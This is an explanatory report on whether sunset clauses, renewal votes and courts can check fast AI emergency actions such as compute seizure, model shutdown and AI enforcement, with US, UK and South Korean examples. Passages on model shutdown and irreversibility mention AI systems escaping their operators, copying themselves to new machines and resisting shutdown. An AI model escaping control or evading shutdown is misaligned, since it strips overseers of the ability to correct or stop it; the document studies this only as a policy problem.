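# Can sunsets, renewal votes and courts check fast or irreversible AI emergency actions?

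## What are the checks, and what emergency actions would they have to stop?

An emergency action is a measure that a government takes under emergency powers, without first going through the usual lawmaking, public consultation or trial. For example, a governor might close a bridge an hour before a flood without a hearing or a vote.

Most constitutional systems accept this speed and rely on checks that come afterwards. The power expires on a set date, the legislature has to vote to renew it, or someone harmed by the order goes to court. These checks developed in response to floods, wars and epidemics, where an order often stays in force for weeks and a late correction still helps. Emergency actions involving artificial intelligence (AI) may be harder to check. A government that feared an AI system, or wanted to use one, might take over computing power, order a model offline, or use AI systems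 to enforce its rules. Some of those steps could take effect within hours and might be impossible to undo a week later.

### How the checks work

A sunset is a date on which a power or an order expires unless someone renews it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), the main US law for directing private industry toward national defence, has had a sunset clause from the start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A renewal vote is the legislative vote needed to keep an emergency power or order in force. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

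Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether a government act is lawful and to set it aside if it is not. Michigan's highest court used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to strike down a 1945 statute that let governors prolong an emergency indefinitely. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* discusses this case alongside the Pennsylvania reform.

A full ruling can take months or years, so courts also issue interim orders. Suppose an agency tells a cloud company to wipe a customer's servers by Friday night. On Friday afternoon, a judge could grant a temporary restraining order, a short order available within hours or days that freezes the situation until a hearing. A preliminary injunction, which judges usually grant only after a hearing, would protect the servers until the court decides the case. A stay suspends an order or judgment while a court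 reviews it. The customer could ask for a stay of the agency's order, but the government could also win a stay of the injunction from an appeals court, and the company could then wipe the servers even though the customer had won the injunction.

### Three kinds of emergency action

Only parts of the following sequences have happened in the United States, so most of the timings are estimates.

Taking control of compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems) or of a whole laboratory begins with a decision by the president or a department head acting for the president. The department then sends the company an order, which might require it to put government work first, reserve a share of its machines, or give officials access to a model. The company's engineers would do most of the work of ending other customers' sessions, reassigning machines and opening accounts for officials.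 They could finish within hours. If they refused, federal agents would have to occupy buildings and find people able to run the equipment, which would probably take days.

A dispute in February 2026 gives some idea of the pace officials have in mind. According to the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on a Tuesday and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday.

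Shutting down a model starts with evidence of danger, such as an incident, a failed test or a warning from the developer. An official with authority over the developer orders it to stop offering the model. Engineers disable the servers that answer users' requests, and any cloud companies that host the model do the same. Users can lose access within minutes or hours of the order. Copies outside the developer's control are harder to shut down. Anyone who has the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it elsewhere, and a system that has escaped its operator's control may be on machines that nobody has identified.

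*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a runaway system's power quickly. Cutting grid power might not stop the system anyway, since data centres in two recent events kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. If the companies will not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, whose slowness would delay the emergency action itself. A fast shutdown therefore depends heavily on the developer's cooperation.

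AI enforcement is the government's use of AI systems to identify people or firms, make decisions about them or act against them. The president or an agency head gives the instruction. Agency staff or contractors connect a model to records, such as payment or travel records, and write the criteria for choosing targets. The system produces a list, and an official or other software acts on each entry by freezing an account, cancelling a permit or sending officers. Building a system like this from scratch probably takes months. Changing the criteria of one already running might take minutes, and the new rule could apply to everyone in the database at once.

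*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. How far that holds depends on the last step of the emergency action. An agency that has to send an officer to somebody's door still depends on that officer, but an agency that only has to block a payment may not need one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal agencies already use AI surveillance tools and that Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, have signalled that they will investigate them.

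### What US law allows in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains. An administration that wanted to act tomorrow would have to use statutes Congress wrote for other purposes.

The most far-reaching of these is probably the DPA. Title I lets the president require a company to perform defence contracts ahead of all others, and compel a capable company to accept such contracts. Agencies regularly use the priority power, including for software. If they applied it to AI, the government would get access to a model before other customers. Title I's allocation power lets the president decide who receives materials, services and facilities, in what amounts, and on whatever conditions the president thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this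 way during the Korean War. Rozenshtein finds little use of the allocation power since then, apart from the redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, wrote *A DPA for the 21st Century* for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper treats allocation as a tool for an emergency, such as a war or another nation's decisive breakthrough in AI.

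Lawyers disagree about how far the compelled-contract and allocation powers reach, mainly about whether the government may demand only what a company already supplies or also things the company would have to create. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have taken the wider view. Baker replies that Congress should have stated such a large power clearly, and did not. Commerce Department regulations partly support him, because they let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous text, an approach known as the major questions doctrine. The government's best answer is that Congress plainly wrote the DPA to compel industry, and that the allocation clause is extremely broad.

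The DPA therefore supports some AI demands much more clearly than others. Priority access to computing time that a data centre already rents out is the easiest to defend. A demand for an existing model without the developer's usage restrictions is contestable, though Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government. An order to retrain a model is harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product and forced retraining may raise free-speech objections. An order to switch a model off for everyone fits the DPA badly, since the act exists to get things made and delivered, though a government lawyer might still try to describe it as an allocation that gives civilian customers nothing.

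The president can use Title I without declaring an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must instead find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without significant disruption and hardship in the civilian market. A pending bill, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

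The DPA no longer permits outright seizure, because Congress let the original act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining powers may soon lapse too, at least temporarily. In September 2026 Congress moved the act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December as part of a stopgap spending law. On 30 November lawmakers had not yet settled on a plan for the next spending law, CBS News reported in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Most of the act's authorities have lapsed before, on 30 September 2025, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025).

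Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. In June 2026 the department used them to block access temporarily to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls can also cover compute, and in November the department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, Lau and colleagues report. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on advanced AI, has said the administration will probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that no specific statute binds the executive when it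 penalises an AI company. Export controls do rest on an act of Congress, so the objection is somewhat too strong, but the act contains no rules written for withdrawing an AI model.

Emergency economic powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. A president who has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad can use it to block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. Such an order could cut off a foreign customer almost at once, but the act is poorly suited to stopping a purely domestic laboratory. Only the president can declare the emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders proclaimed AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December, but his speech changed no law, as Gioino notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Courts do enforce limits on these powers, and the Supreme Court has struck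 down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

State laws, as written, may give governors broader powers. Many define a disaster widely enough to cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, the Cato Institute points out, and a declaration often lets the governor commandeer private property. Legislators wrote these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and it is hard to predict how a court would apply them to a data centre.

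As of early December 2026, no federal statute expressly empowers an official to order a dangerous model offline or to take over an AI laboratory. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, is still a bill, and Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI has made no progress since September. In late November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three proposals for emergency shutdowns in California and Congress, none of them law. Enforcement by AI may need less new legislation, because an agency that can already freeze an account on a clerk's decision will probably claim that it can also freeze one on an AI model's decision.

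### Comparing the two times

Time to check is the time from an order to the earliest binding decision a legislature or court can make on it. Time to irreversibility is how long after the order most of its effects can still be undone. Both are measured from the order, so they can be compared directly. If the time to check is shorter, the court or legislature can still undo most of the effects. If it is longer, a decision can still award compensation or discourage a repetition, but it cannot restore what the order destroyed.

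If the cloud company finishes wiping the servers eight hours after the government's order, and a judge grants a restraining order after two days, the restraining order comes 40 hours too late. If the government instead takes a third of a data centre's capacity for six months, the same restraining order would prevent nearly all of the harm. Courts can sometimes grant restraining orders within days, according to Rozenshtein. Legislatures tend to be slower. On 8 August the Senate passed the stopgap law that extended the DPA, and the House cleared it 24 days later, on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The old deadline was still a month away, though, so Congress had little reason to hurry.

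The danger that prompted an order can become irreversible too. If an AI system is copying itself to new machines, a judge who suspends a shutdown order for two days may allow harm that no later ruling can repair. A court that can stop an abusive order within hours can also stop a justified one, and it will have little evidence by then to tell them apart.

Some checks fail because they come too late, and others because they are too weak: a judge defers to the president's claims about national security, officials ignore a ruling, or a legislature renews a power out of habit. Congress has reauthorized the Defense Production Act at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Frequent renewal alone does not prove that the sunset is ineffective, since Congress used the first renewal, in 1953, to drop four of the act's seven original powers.

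The government can sometimes get what it wants through a threat that no court ever reviews. Rozenshtein argues that in the February dispute, Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change what Anthropic did, whether or not he could win in court. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. When a company gives in to such a threat, the government issues no order and the company files no lawsuit, so even a court that could rule within an hour would have no case to decide.

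## When is an AI emergency action irreversible?

Most emergency actions have several parts, and some are much easier to undo than others. Suppose the government takes over a laboratory's data centre for two weeks and copies a model. Afterwards, officials can hand back the building and the chips. They can also say they have deleted their copy of the model, but the laboratory cannot confirm this.

Every loss is irreversible in one sense because, as the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, time runs in one direction. A company that loses an afternoon of computing never gets that afternoon back. Sunstein suggests asking what it would cost to restore the earlier state, which makes irreversibility a matter of degree. How much the loss matters is a separate question. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but hardly anyone takes special precautions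 against it.

### Why some effects are permanent

Sunstein writes about forests, species and the climate. For computers and companies, irreversibility can be physical, legal, economic or strategic, and these kinds call for different remedies.

An effect is physically irreversible if nobody can rebuild what was there before. Deleting the last copy of a model is an example.

An action is legally irreversible when what was taken still exists but the law no longer requires its return. If a seizure bankrupts a small cloud company and someone buys its data centre in good faith, a judge who later finds the seizure unlawful will probably not evict the buyer.

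Economic irreversibility comes mostly from sunk costs, meaning money that nobody can recover. A laboratory that spends $50 million moving its work abroad to escape a threatened seizure does not get the money back if the government drops the threat.

A loss is strategically irreversible when others act while the order is in force and cancelling the order does not undo what they did. If a laboratory three months ahead of its closest rival loses its training cluster for six weeks, its lead may have halved by the time it gets the cluster back.

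Money can reasonably compensate for many economic losses, and a legislature could reduce some legal losses by changing the rules on who gets property back. Neither remedy helps much with physical or strategic losses, so any check on the actions that cause them has to happen before the loss occurs.

Money is also a poor remedy for some losses, even when it is paid. Sunstein argues that people who call the extinction of a species irreversible often mean that the species was unique and that no sum of money is the same kind of thing. In his view, measuring such goods on the same scale as money misdescribes them, though he does not claim that they are infinitely valuable. Liberty is a good example, because even a generous payment to a man whom the government wrongly detained for nine days does not give him those days back.

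### Which parts can anyone undo?

Seized chips are the easiest part of a compute takeover to return. The owner loses some weeks of use, and a court can value that loss at the market rental rate. Customers can resume interrupted work from the last saved point, if the engineers saved one and nobody wiped the storage. By then, some customers will have moved to a competitor and some engineers will have taken other jobs. The company can win a few of them back, but it will probably have to pay to do so.

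Copied weights are much harder to recall. The best openly published models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. A 10-gigabit connection can transfer that much in under 15 minutes. A judge could order officials the next day to delete their copy, but Barnett describes verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) allows for cases like this, where outsiders may never know whether a repair was good enough.

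Whether a shutdown is reversible depends mainly on whether the developer pauses the model or deletes it. The developer can restart a paused model within hours if someone has preserved the weights, which the law could require. If the developer has deleted every copy, it has to train the model again, which would probably take months and produce a somewhat different model.

Deleting every copy of a model is hard, though. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions, Barnett notes, and a developer could extract a copy more easily than an outside thief could. An honest developer that obeys a deletion order may therefore lose its model permanently, while a dishonest one keeps a copy, so the order might not remove the danger.

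It may be impossible to fully shut down an AI system once it has escaped. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) are unsure whether anyone could stop a system that had spread widely across personal computers.

How far an AI enforcement action can be reversed depends on what happens to people after the system acts. An agency can unfreeze a bank account in minutes, but that does not undo an eviction that followed because the account's owner missed the rent. If a system freezes 50,000 accounts overnight, the agency can lift the freezes just as quickly, but finding and repairing the consequences would take far longer because somebody would have to go through them person by person. Depending on its timing, even a brief freeze can have permanent effects. If the government blocks an opposition party's accounts in the last week of a campaign,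 releasing the money after the election is too late for the party to spend it on that campaign. Exposure of private data is only partly reversible. An agency can delete a database that combines payment and travel records, but its staff may remember what they read, and it cannot be sure of finding every copy that other agencies made.

Ending an order therefore doesn't necessarily undo its effects. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online forum post, distinguishes effects that fade once people stop causing them from effects that somebody must actively reverse. The queue for computing time clears once the government stops jumping it, but a name stays on a watch list until someone removes it.

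### The value of keeping options open

A government has a reason to postpone steps it cannot undo when it is unsure how dangerous a model is. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this reasoning for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In the example that Sunstein takes from them, officials must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it before they know what each choice is worth. They can change their minds next year only if they preserve the forest. Arrow and Fisher conclude that officials should adjust the expected benefits of logging downward to reflect the options they would lose.

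Economists call the gain from waiting the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best choice for someone who must commit now.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a paused model has an even chance of being dangerous. Restarting it would bring benefits of 100 if it is safe and harm of 200 if it is dangerous, so restarting it today has an expected value of −50. Deleting it today has a value of 0. The developer could instead keep the weights offline and under guard for two weeks, at a cost of 10, while testers find out whether the model is dangerous, and then restart it if it is safe or delete it if it is not. The expected value of waiting is half of 100, minus 10, which is 40. Waiting is therefore worth 40 more than deletion, the best immediate choice, so the quasi-option value is 40.

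Waiting has no such advantage if nobody would learn anything from the tests, as the OECD stresses. It would also lose its advantage if the risk of theft raised the cost of keeping the weights from 10 to more than 50, in which case immediate deletion would be better.

Temporary restraining orders rest on similar reasoning, though courts have their own test for when a threatened harm is "irreparable" enough to justify one.

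### How quickly does a late check lose its value?

Preserving an option only helps if somebody uses it in time. A simple formula, again with invented numbers, shows how delay could reduce the harm that a ruling can prevent. The formula assumes that the share of an abusive order's harm that a ruling could still prevent is e^(−T/τ), where T is the time to check in days, e is about 2.718, and τ (tau) is a number of days that sets how fast the share falls. A small τ means that the harm becomes permanent quickly.

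With τ = 3 days, a ruling after 1 day could still prevent about 72% of the harm, a ruling after 7 days about 10%, and a ruling after 14 days less than 1%.

The ruling also has to be correct, so we then multiply by the chance that the reviewer decides correctly. A hasty reviewer might rule on day 1 and be right 40% of the time, while a careful one might rule on day 14 and be right 80% of the time.

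| Day of ruling | Harm still avoidable | Average harm prevented if right 40% of the time | Average harm prevented if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 29% | 57% |
| 3 | 37% | 15% | 29% |
| 7 | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| 14 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

On average, the hasty reviewer prevents 29% of the harm and the careful reviewer prevents 0.8%, even though the careful reviewer is right twice as often. The careful reviewer would have to rule by about day 3 to prevent as much harm as the hasty one.

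This result depends heavily on τ. If the harm became permanent ten times more slowly, with τ = 30 days, the hasty reviewer would prevent about 39% of it and the careful one about 50%. They would prevent equal shares if τ were about 19 days. A court that takes two weeks might therefore be a good check on a long occupation of a data centre but nearly useless against a quick deletion.

The avoidable share of harm rarely declines so smoothly. When engineers delete the only copy of a model, that share falls from 100% to zero at once. An order with several parts would need several values of τ, and adding the results would require measuring lost liberty and lost revenue on the same scale. The formula also omits compensation and deterrence, as when an official never issues an abusive order because he expects to lose in court.

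A more serious problem is that the formula counts only the harm from abusive orders. By that standard, the best policy would be to block every order on day 1, which would prevent 72% of the harm. Even a coin toss on day 1 would prevent 36%, more than the hasty reviewer does. But blocking every order would also block all the justified ones, and a coin toss would block about half of them. If the hasty reviewer is also right about only 40% of justified orders, she blocks 60% of them.

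### Failing to act can be irreversible too

A check can therefore fail in two ways. Wrongful action occurs when the government takes an abusive or needless measure and nobody stops it. Wrongful blocking occurs when a court, a legislature or an automatic rule stops a justified measure.

Acting needlessly and failing to act can both do permanent harm. Sunstein makes a similar point about climate policy. Warming may be irreversible, but so is much of the spending needed to limit it, and a switch to nuclear power could also bring irreversible harms. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. An official could cite that advice to justify shutting down a dangerous model, and a critic could cite it to oppose giving any official that power.

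Barnett makes the case for worrying about inaction by asking whether governments that later wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. He considers a plan that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let countries verify each other's compliance. He lists 15 developments that could defeat it, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

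Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year on the estimates Barnett cites. As algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering the compute limit and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, the plan would probably fail.

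Training and releasing such a model are also on the list. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. Before the model exists, governments can focus on a small number of very large data centres, but once copies circulate, they would have to watch every small cluster that could run one.

Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. He therefore wants governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer evidence. On this view, even a brief suspension of a justified shutdown order could last too long.

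Barnett's argument is weaker support for any particular emergency order. The ratings are his own judgements, and if nobody can locate the point of no return, officials can always claim that it is near. Most of what he recommends is preparation, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do, and he says these steps are not a halt. Wrongful action could also permanently limit future choices. Barnett and colleagues name an extreme concentration of power, possibly leading to entrenched authoritarian rule, as one of the dangers that a halt on AI development should address. Emergency powers over AI might make that danger more likely.

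The case for delay therefore depends on how fast the danger is growing as well as how fast the order takes effect. Suppose a judge freezes an order for two days before anyone carries it out, and the order turns out to have been justified. If its potential benefit declines with τ = 3 days, the freeze destroys about 49% of that benefit. If the danger grows slowly and τ is 30 days, the freeze destroys only about 6%, so it does little harm even when the order is probably justified. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports waiting in that case, but supports it much less when waiting also destroys options.

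Sometimes a judge can avoid the choice by splitting the order. If the government wants to take a model offline and delete it, the judge could let it take the model offline at once and suspend only the deletion. If the government seizes a data centre, she could let officials use the machines but forbid them to copy any weights before a hearing. Splitting the order works only if the reversible part is enough to contain the danger.

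## What can sunsets and renewal votes stop, and how soon?

A sunset takes effect without a judge or proof that an official abused the power. But it only ends the authority to take further steps, and what officials have already done normally stands.

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976, which sets out how a national emergency begins and ends, follows this rule. Once an emergency ends, the president must stop using the powers that depended on it. Ending the emergency does not cancel actions officials have already taken or penalties people have already incurred, according to the act's text on govinfo. A company that incurred a fine on day 3 for refusing an order would still owe it if the emergency ended on day 10. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days. The lapse does not affect anything officials did under the regulations,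 and ministers can make new ones.

Clauses like these protect people who relied on an order. If the end of an emergency made every earlier act unlawful, a cloud company that had obeyed the government could face lawsuits from the customers it cut off. A legislature could also require officials to restore what they had changed, but neither clause does so.

### Continuing measures and single acts

How much a sunset can stop therefore depends on how much of the emergency action has not yet been carried out. Suppose that on 1 March the government bans a company from offering a model to the public for a year and orders it to hand over a copy of the weights. Officials have the copy by 2 March, and the legislature ends the emergency on 8 March.

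The vote shortens the ban, a continuing measure, from 365 days to seven, which prevents about 98% of the lost access. It doesn't prevent any of the copying of the weights, because copying them is a single act.

The vote might still limit what officials do with the copy. If they run the model for a new purpose on 9 March, the company could argue that this is a new act requiring authority that no longer exists. The government would probably reply that it acquired the copy lawfully and may use it like anything else it owns. To avoid this argument, a legislature would have to say in the statute whether the right to use a copy ends with the emergency.

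AI enforcement can combine both types of action. If a system produces a new list of accounts to freeze every morning, expiry stops future lists but does not undo the effects of earlier ones.

Even a continuing measure can have effects that outlast its legal authority. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws keep affecting behaviour after they expire, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. For example, a cloud company that stopped serving a certain kind of customer during an emergency might never start again.

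### How soon do legislatures get a say?

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) compared the time limits in several constitutions, including those of Poland and South Africa. The table sets these beside four other systems and lists the first deadline that matters for each legislature and what follows from it.

| System | First deadline | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | None; the National Assembly can vote at any time | The president must lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it |
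| United Kingdom | 7 days after ministers lay the regulations before Parliament | The regulations lapse unless both Houses have approved them |
| Canada | 7 sitting days after the declaration for ministers to table a motion confirming it | Either House can revoke the declaration by voting the motion down |
| South Africa | 21 days | The emergency lapses unless the National Assembly extends it |
| Poland | 90 days at most | The emergency ends unless the Sejm, the more powerful chamber, approves a single 60-day extension; the Sejm can also annul it earlier |
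| United States (federal) | 6 months | Congress is supposed to consider ending the emergency, which continues unless a resolution ending it becomes law |

These deadlines are mostly far too long to check a fast AI action. In the earlier example with τ = 3 days, a vote on day 21 could prevent only about 0.1% of the harm.

Whether an emergency measure ends when lawmakers do nothing matters as much as how many days it can last. Without a vote, the measure ends in the UK and South Africa but continues in the United States. The National Emergencies Act appears to require a vote every six months, but the House and Senate treat it as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023). An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, as PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1622* explains, so the president who declared the emergency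 also decides whether it continues.

Congress can try to end an emergency before the six months are up. The act provides a fast-track procedure that lets a simple majority in each chamber reach a final vote. In each chamber, the committee gets 15 days and the full chamber three more, so the process can take 36 days even if everyone keeps to the timetable. The president can then veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In 2019 Congress took 27 days to pass a resolution ending President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed it the next day, and the House failed to override the veto.

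The UK has a tighter schedule, partly because the law provides for times when Parliament is away. Under section 27 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, ministers must lay emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless Parliament approves them. If Parliament is not due to sit within five days, the act requires its recall within that period. If ministers waited for the recall to lay the regulations, they might last until about day 11 without approval.

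A prompt vote may also be a weak check. When a committee of MPs examined the bill, one member said that a government with a majority could normally expect Parliament to approve its regulations, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2003). The member did not object to the seven-day vote but wanted ministers to seek a full act of Parliament after the initial period instead of repeatedly extending the regulations.

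### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

The best evidence that a legislature can act within hours comes from South Korea. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of "anti-state activities". By 23:04 police had blocked every entrance to the Assembly. At 23:25 the martial law commander banned all political activity by decree, including the Assembly's.

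Lawmakers were already finding ways in. The Speaker and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, each climbed a fence, and Lee broadcast his climb live. Military helicopters approached the grounds at about 23:50. Soldiers tried a back door shortly after midnight, and at 00:36 they broke windows and entered the building. Staff piled furniture against the doors of the main chamber and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

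The session opened at 00:48. At 01:02, two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration, all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. Troops began to withdraw nine minutes later. Yoon did not yield until 04:26, and his cabinet formally ended martial law at 04:30, about six hours after it began.

The constitution helped because the Assembly has one chamber, did not have to wait for a deadline, and could make a demand that the president could not veto. The demand needed 151 of 300 votes. The opposition supplied 172, and a faction of Yoon's own party supplied another 18. If his loyalists had held 150 seats, the Assembly probably would not have voted under the same rules.

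The lawmakers also had to be in the room to vote. Enough of them were near the Assembly late on a Tuesday evening and got past the police. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict, Yoon told commanders that the lawmakers did not seem to have a quorum yet and that troops should break down the doors and drag them out.

The troops were slow, and some of their commanders refused to cooperate. From 22:48 the force bound for the Assembly asked several times to fly through restricted airspace, but the capital's defence command withheld permission until 23:31 because nobody would explain the purpose of the flights. Soldiers got into the building only 12 minutes before the session opened, so the 43-minute delay may have decided the outcome. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-geun, judged the order to remove lawmakers illegal and told his troops not to enter the chamber. In its verdict,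 translated in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the court attributed the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

The vote did not undo everything. Soldiers had also gone to the National Election Commission, where they took staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems, according to The Korea Herald. Ending martial law removed any claim that they could stay, but it did not erase the footage. Copied AI model weights pose the same problem on a larger scale, since ending an emergency power does not delete the copies.

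The Constitutional Court punished Yoon for an abuse that the Assembly's vote had already stopped. It held eleven hearings between 14 January and 25 February 2025, according to USALI's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, and removed him from office on 4 April, four months after the declaration. The decision was unanimous (8–0), as I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* reports.

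An AI emergency action would probably give lawmakers less time and less warning than Yoon's declaration of martial law did. Yoon announced it on television and needed helicopters and hundreds of soldiers to carry it out. An order to copy a model could be secret and need only a few engineers. At the transfer speed given earlier, copying a leading open model takes under 15 minutes, so officials could have made about ten copies one after another before the Assembly voted. The episode gives more reason to think lawmakers could stop a continuing measure, such as a long takeover of a data centre.

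### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, wrote his essay after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He expected terrorist attacks to recur and feared that after each one politicians would pass repressive laws that then became permanent. He proposed letting governments use extraordinary powers for a short time while making those powers steadily harder to keep.

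Under Ackerman's plan, the executive can act alone for at most one week if the legislature is in session and two weeks if it is not. The emergency then expires unless a majority of the legislature approves it, which extends it for two or three months. Each later renewal lasts two months. The first needs 60% of the votes, the second 70% and all the rest 80%, a rise that Ackerman calls the "supermajoritarian escalator". In a legislature of 100 members who all vote, 41 could block the first of these renewals, 31 the second and 21 any later one.

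South Africa already had a simple version, which required a 60% majority for each extension after the first. He doubted that this was enough in a country where one party held 266 of 400 seats, or about 67%. He also proposed that after an emergency expires, the majority needed to declare another should fall in steps, on the same schedule as it rose. This would prevent a government from escaping an 80% requirement by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day.

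If officials finish an action on day two, the first vote comes five days too late to stop it. The government would probably win that vote anyway. Ackerman thinks it "overwhelmingly likely" that a bare majority will back the emergency just after an attack, which doesn't trouble him because he relies on the later votes. His reasoning rests on detention, where the harm grows with time. Holding an innocent man for six months disrupts his life far more than holding him for a week, but the harm from copying weights is not much worse by the sixth month.

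The rising majorities could still influence what happens on day two. Ackerman argues that a president who expects to need the opposition's votes in a few months will use emergency powers cautiously from the start. That should restrain a president who wants to run a laboratory for a year, but it does little if he only wants the model weights, because he can take them on day two and let the emergency expire on day seven without a vote.

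The oversight provisions in Ackerman's plan may be more useful here. He wants opposition members to hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents, and a public inquiry afterwards. Such a committee might discover a secret copying order within days. It could not recall the copy, but it could stop officials from making another or give the company the information it needs to sue.

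The plan also makes it more likely, as time passes, that a minority will block a measure that is still needed. Suppose the government has cut off part of a data centre to contain a dangerous AI system, and the system is still dangerous in month eight. Under the 80% rule, 21 members out of 100 could end the containment even if everyone else wanted to keep it. Ackerman would reply that a large majority will hold if the threat is plain enough, as when terrorists strike repeatedly, but if the containment works, there will be no new disasters to persuade the doubters.

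He criticises Poland's rigid limit of one extension, whatever the conditions, because a government that still faces a real crisis may start to ignore the law. His own rule allows further extensions with enough support, but 80% may be unrealistic for an AI danger that only experts can see.

### Gersen's case for temporary laws

Ackerman's time limits apply to a particular emergency, but legislatures can also set a time limit on the law that grants the power. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) studies statutes with a clause that ends their legal authority on a set date, and defends them as a response to newly recognised risks. Lawmakers can act before they understand a danger, then decide again when they know more.

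A set expiry date also makes inaction favor a law's opponents instead of its supporters. The USA PATRIOT Act expanded surveillance after the 2001 attacks. Congress could have repealed it at any time, but legislatures often leave old laws alone. Sunset clauses in the act forced supporters of its temporary powers to win another vote to keep them. Such clauses seem well suited to an emergency AI law, since a legislature writing one in 2026 would have to guess what models will be able to do in 2029.

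In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues that sunsets harm the legislative process and, contrary to their defenders' claims, tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. But Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, finds that US state sunset laws work best when legislators might really let the law expire and when they renew it by active choice rather than habit.

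That condition may be hard to meet for emergency AI powers. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would replace it. Suppose a temporary shutdown law is about to expire and no other statute lets anyone order a dangerous model offline. Legislators who think the law gives officials too much power may still renew it because they think having no shutdown power would be worse. A modest permanent law might therefore make it more credible that a stronger temporary law will expire.

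Gersen's proposal does even less than Ackerman's to stop an action that ends on day two, because the underlying law may have years left to run. It can help only if the law expires before the crisis, so that officials never have the power. But this blocks justified actions too. If the Defense Production Act lapsed on 11 December 2026 and an AI crisis began the next day, the government could not use the Act to demand computing power, whether its reasons were good or bad.

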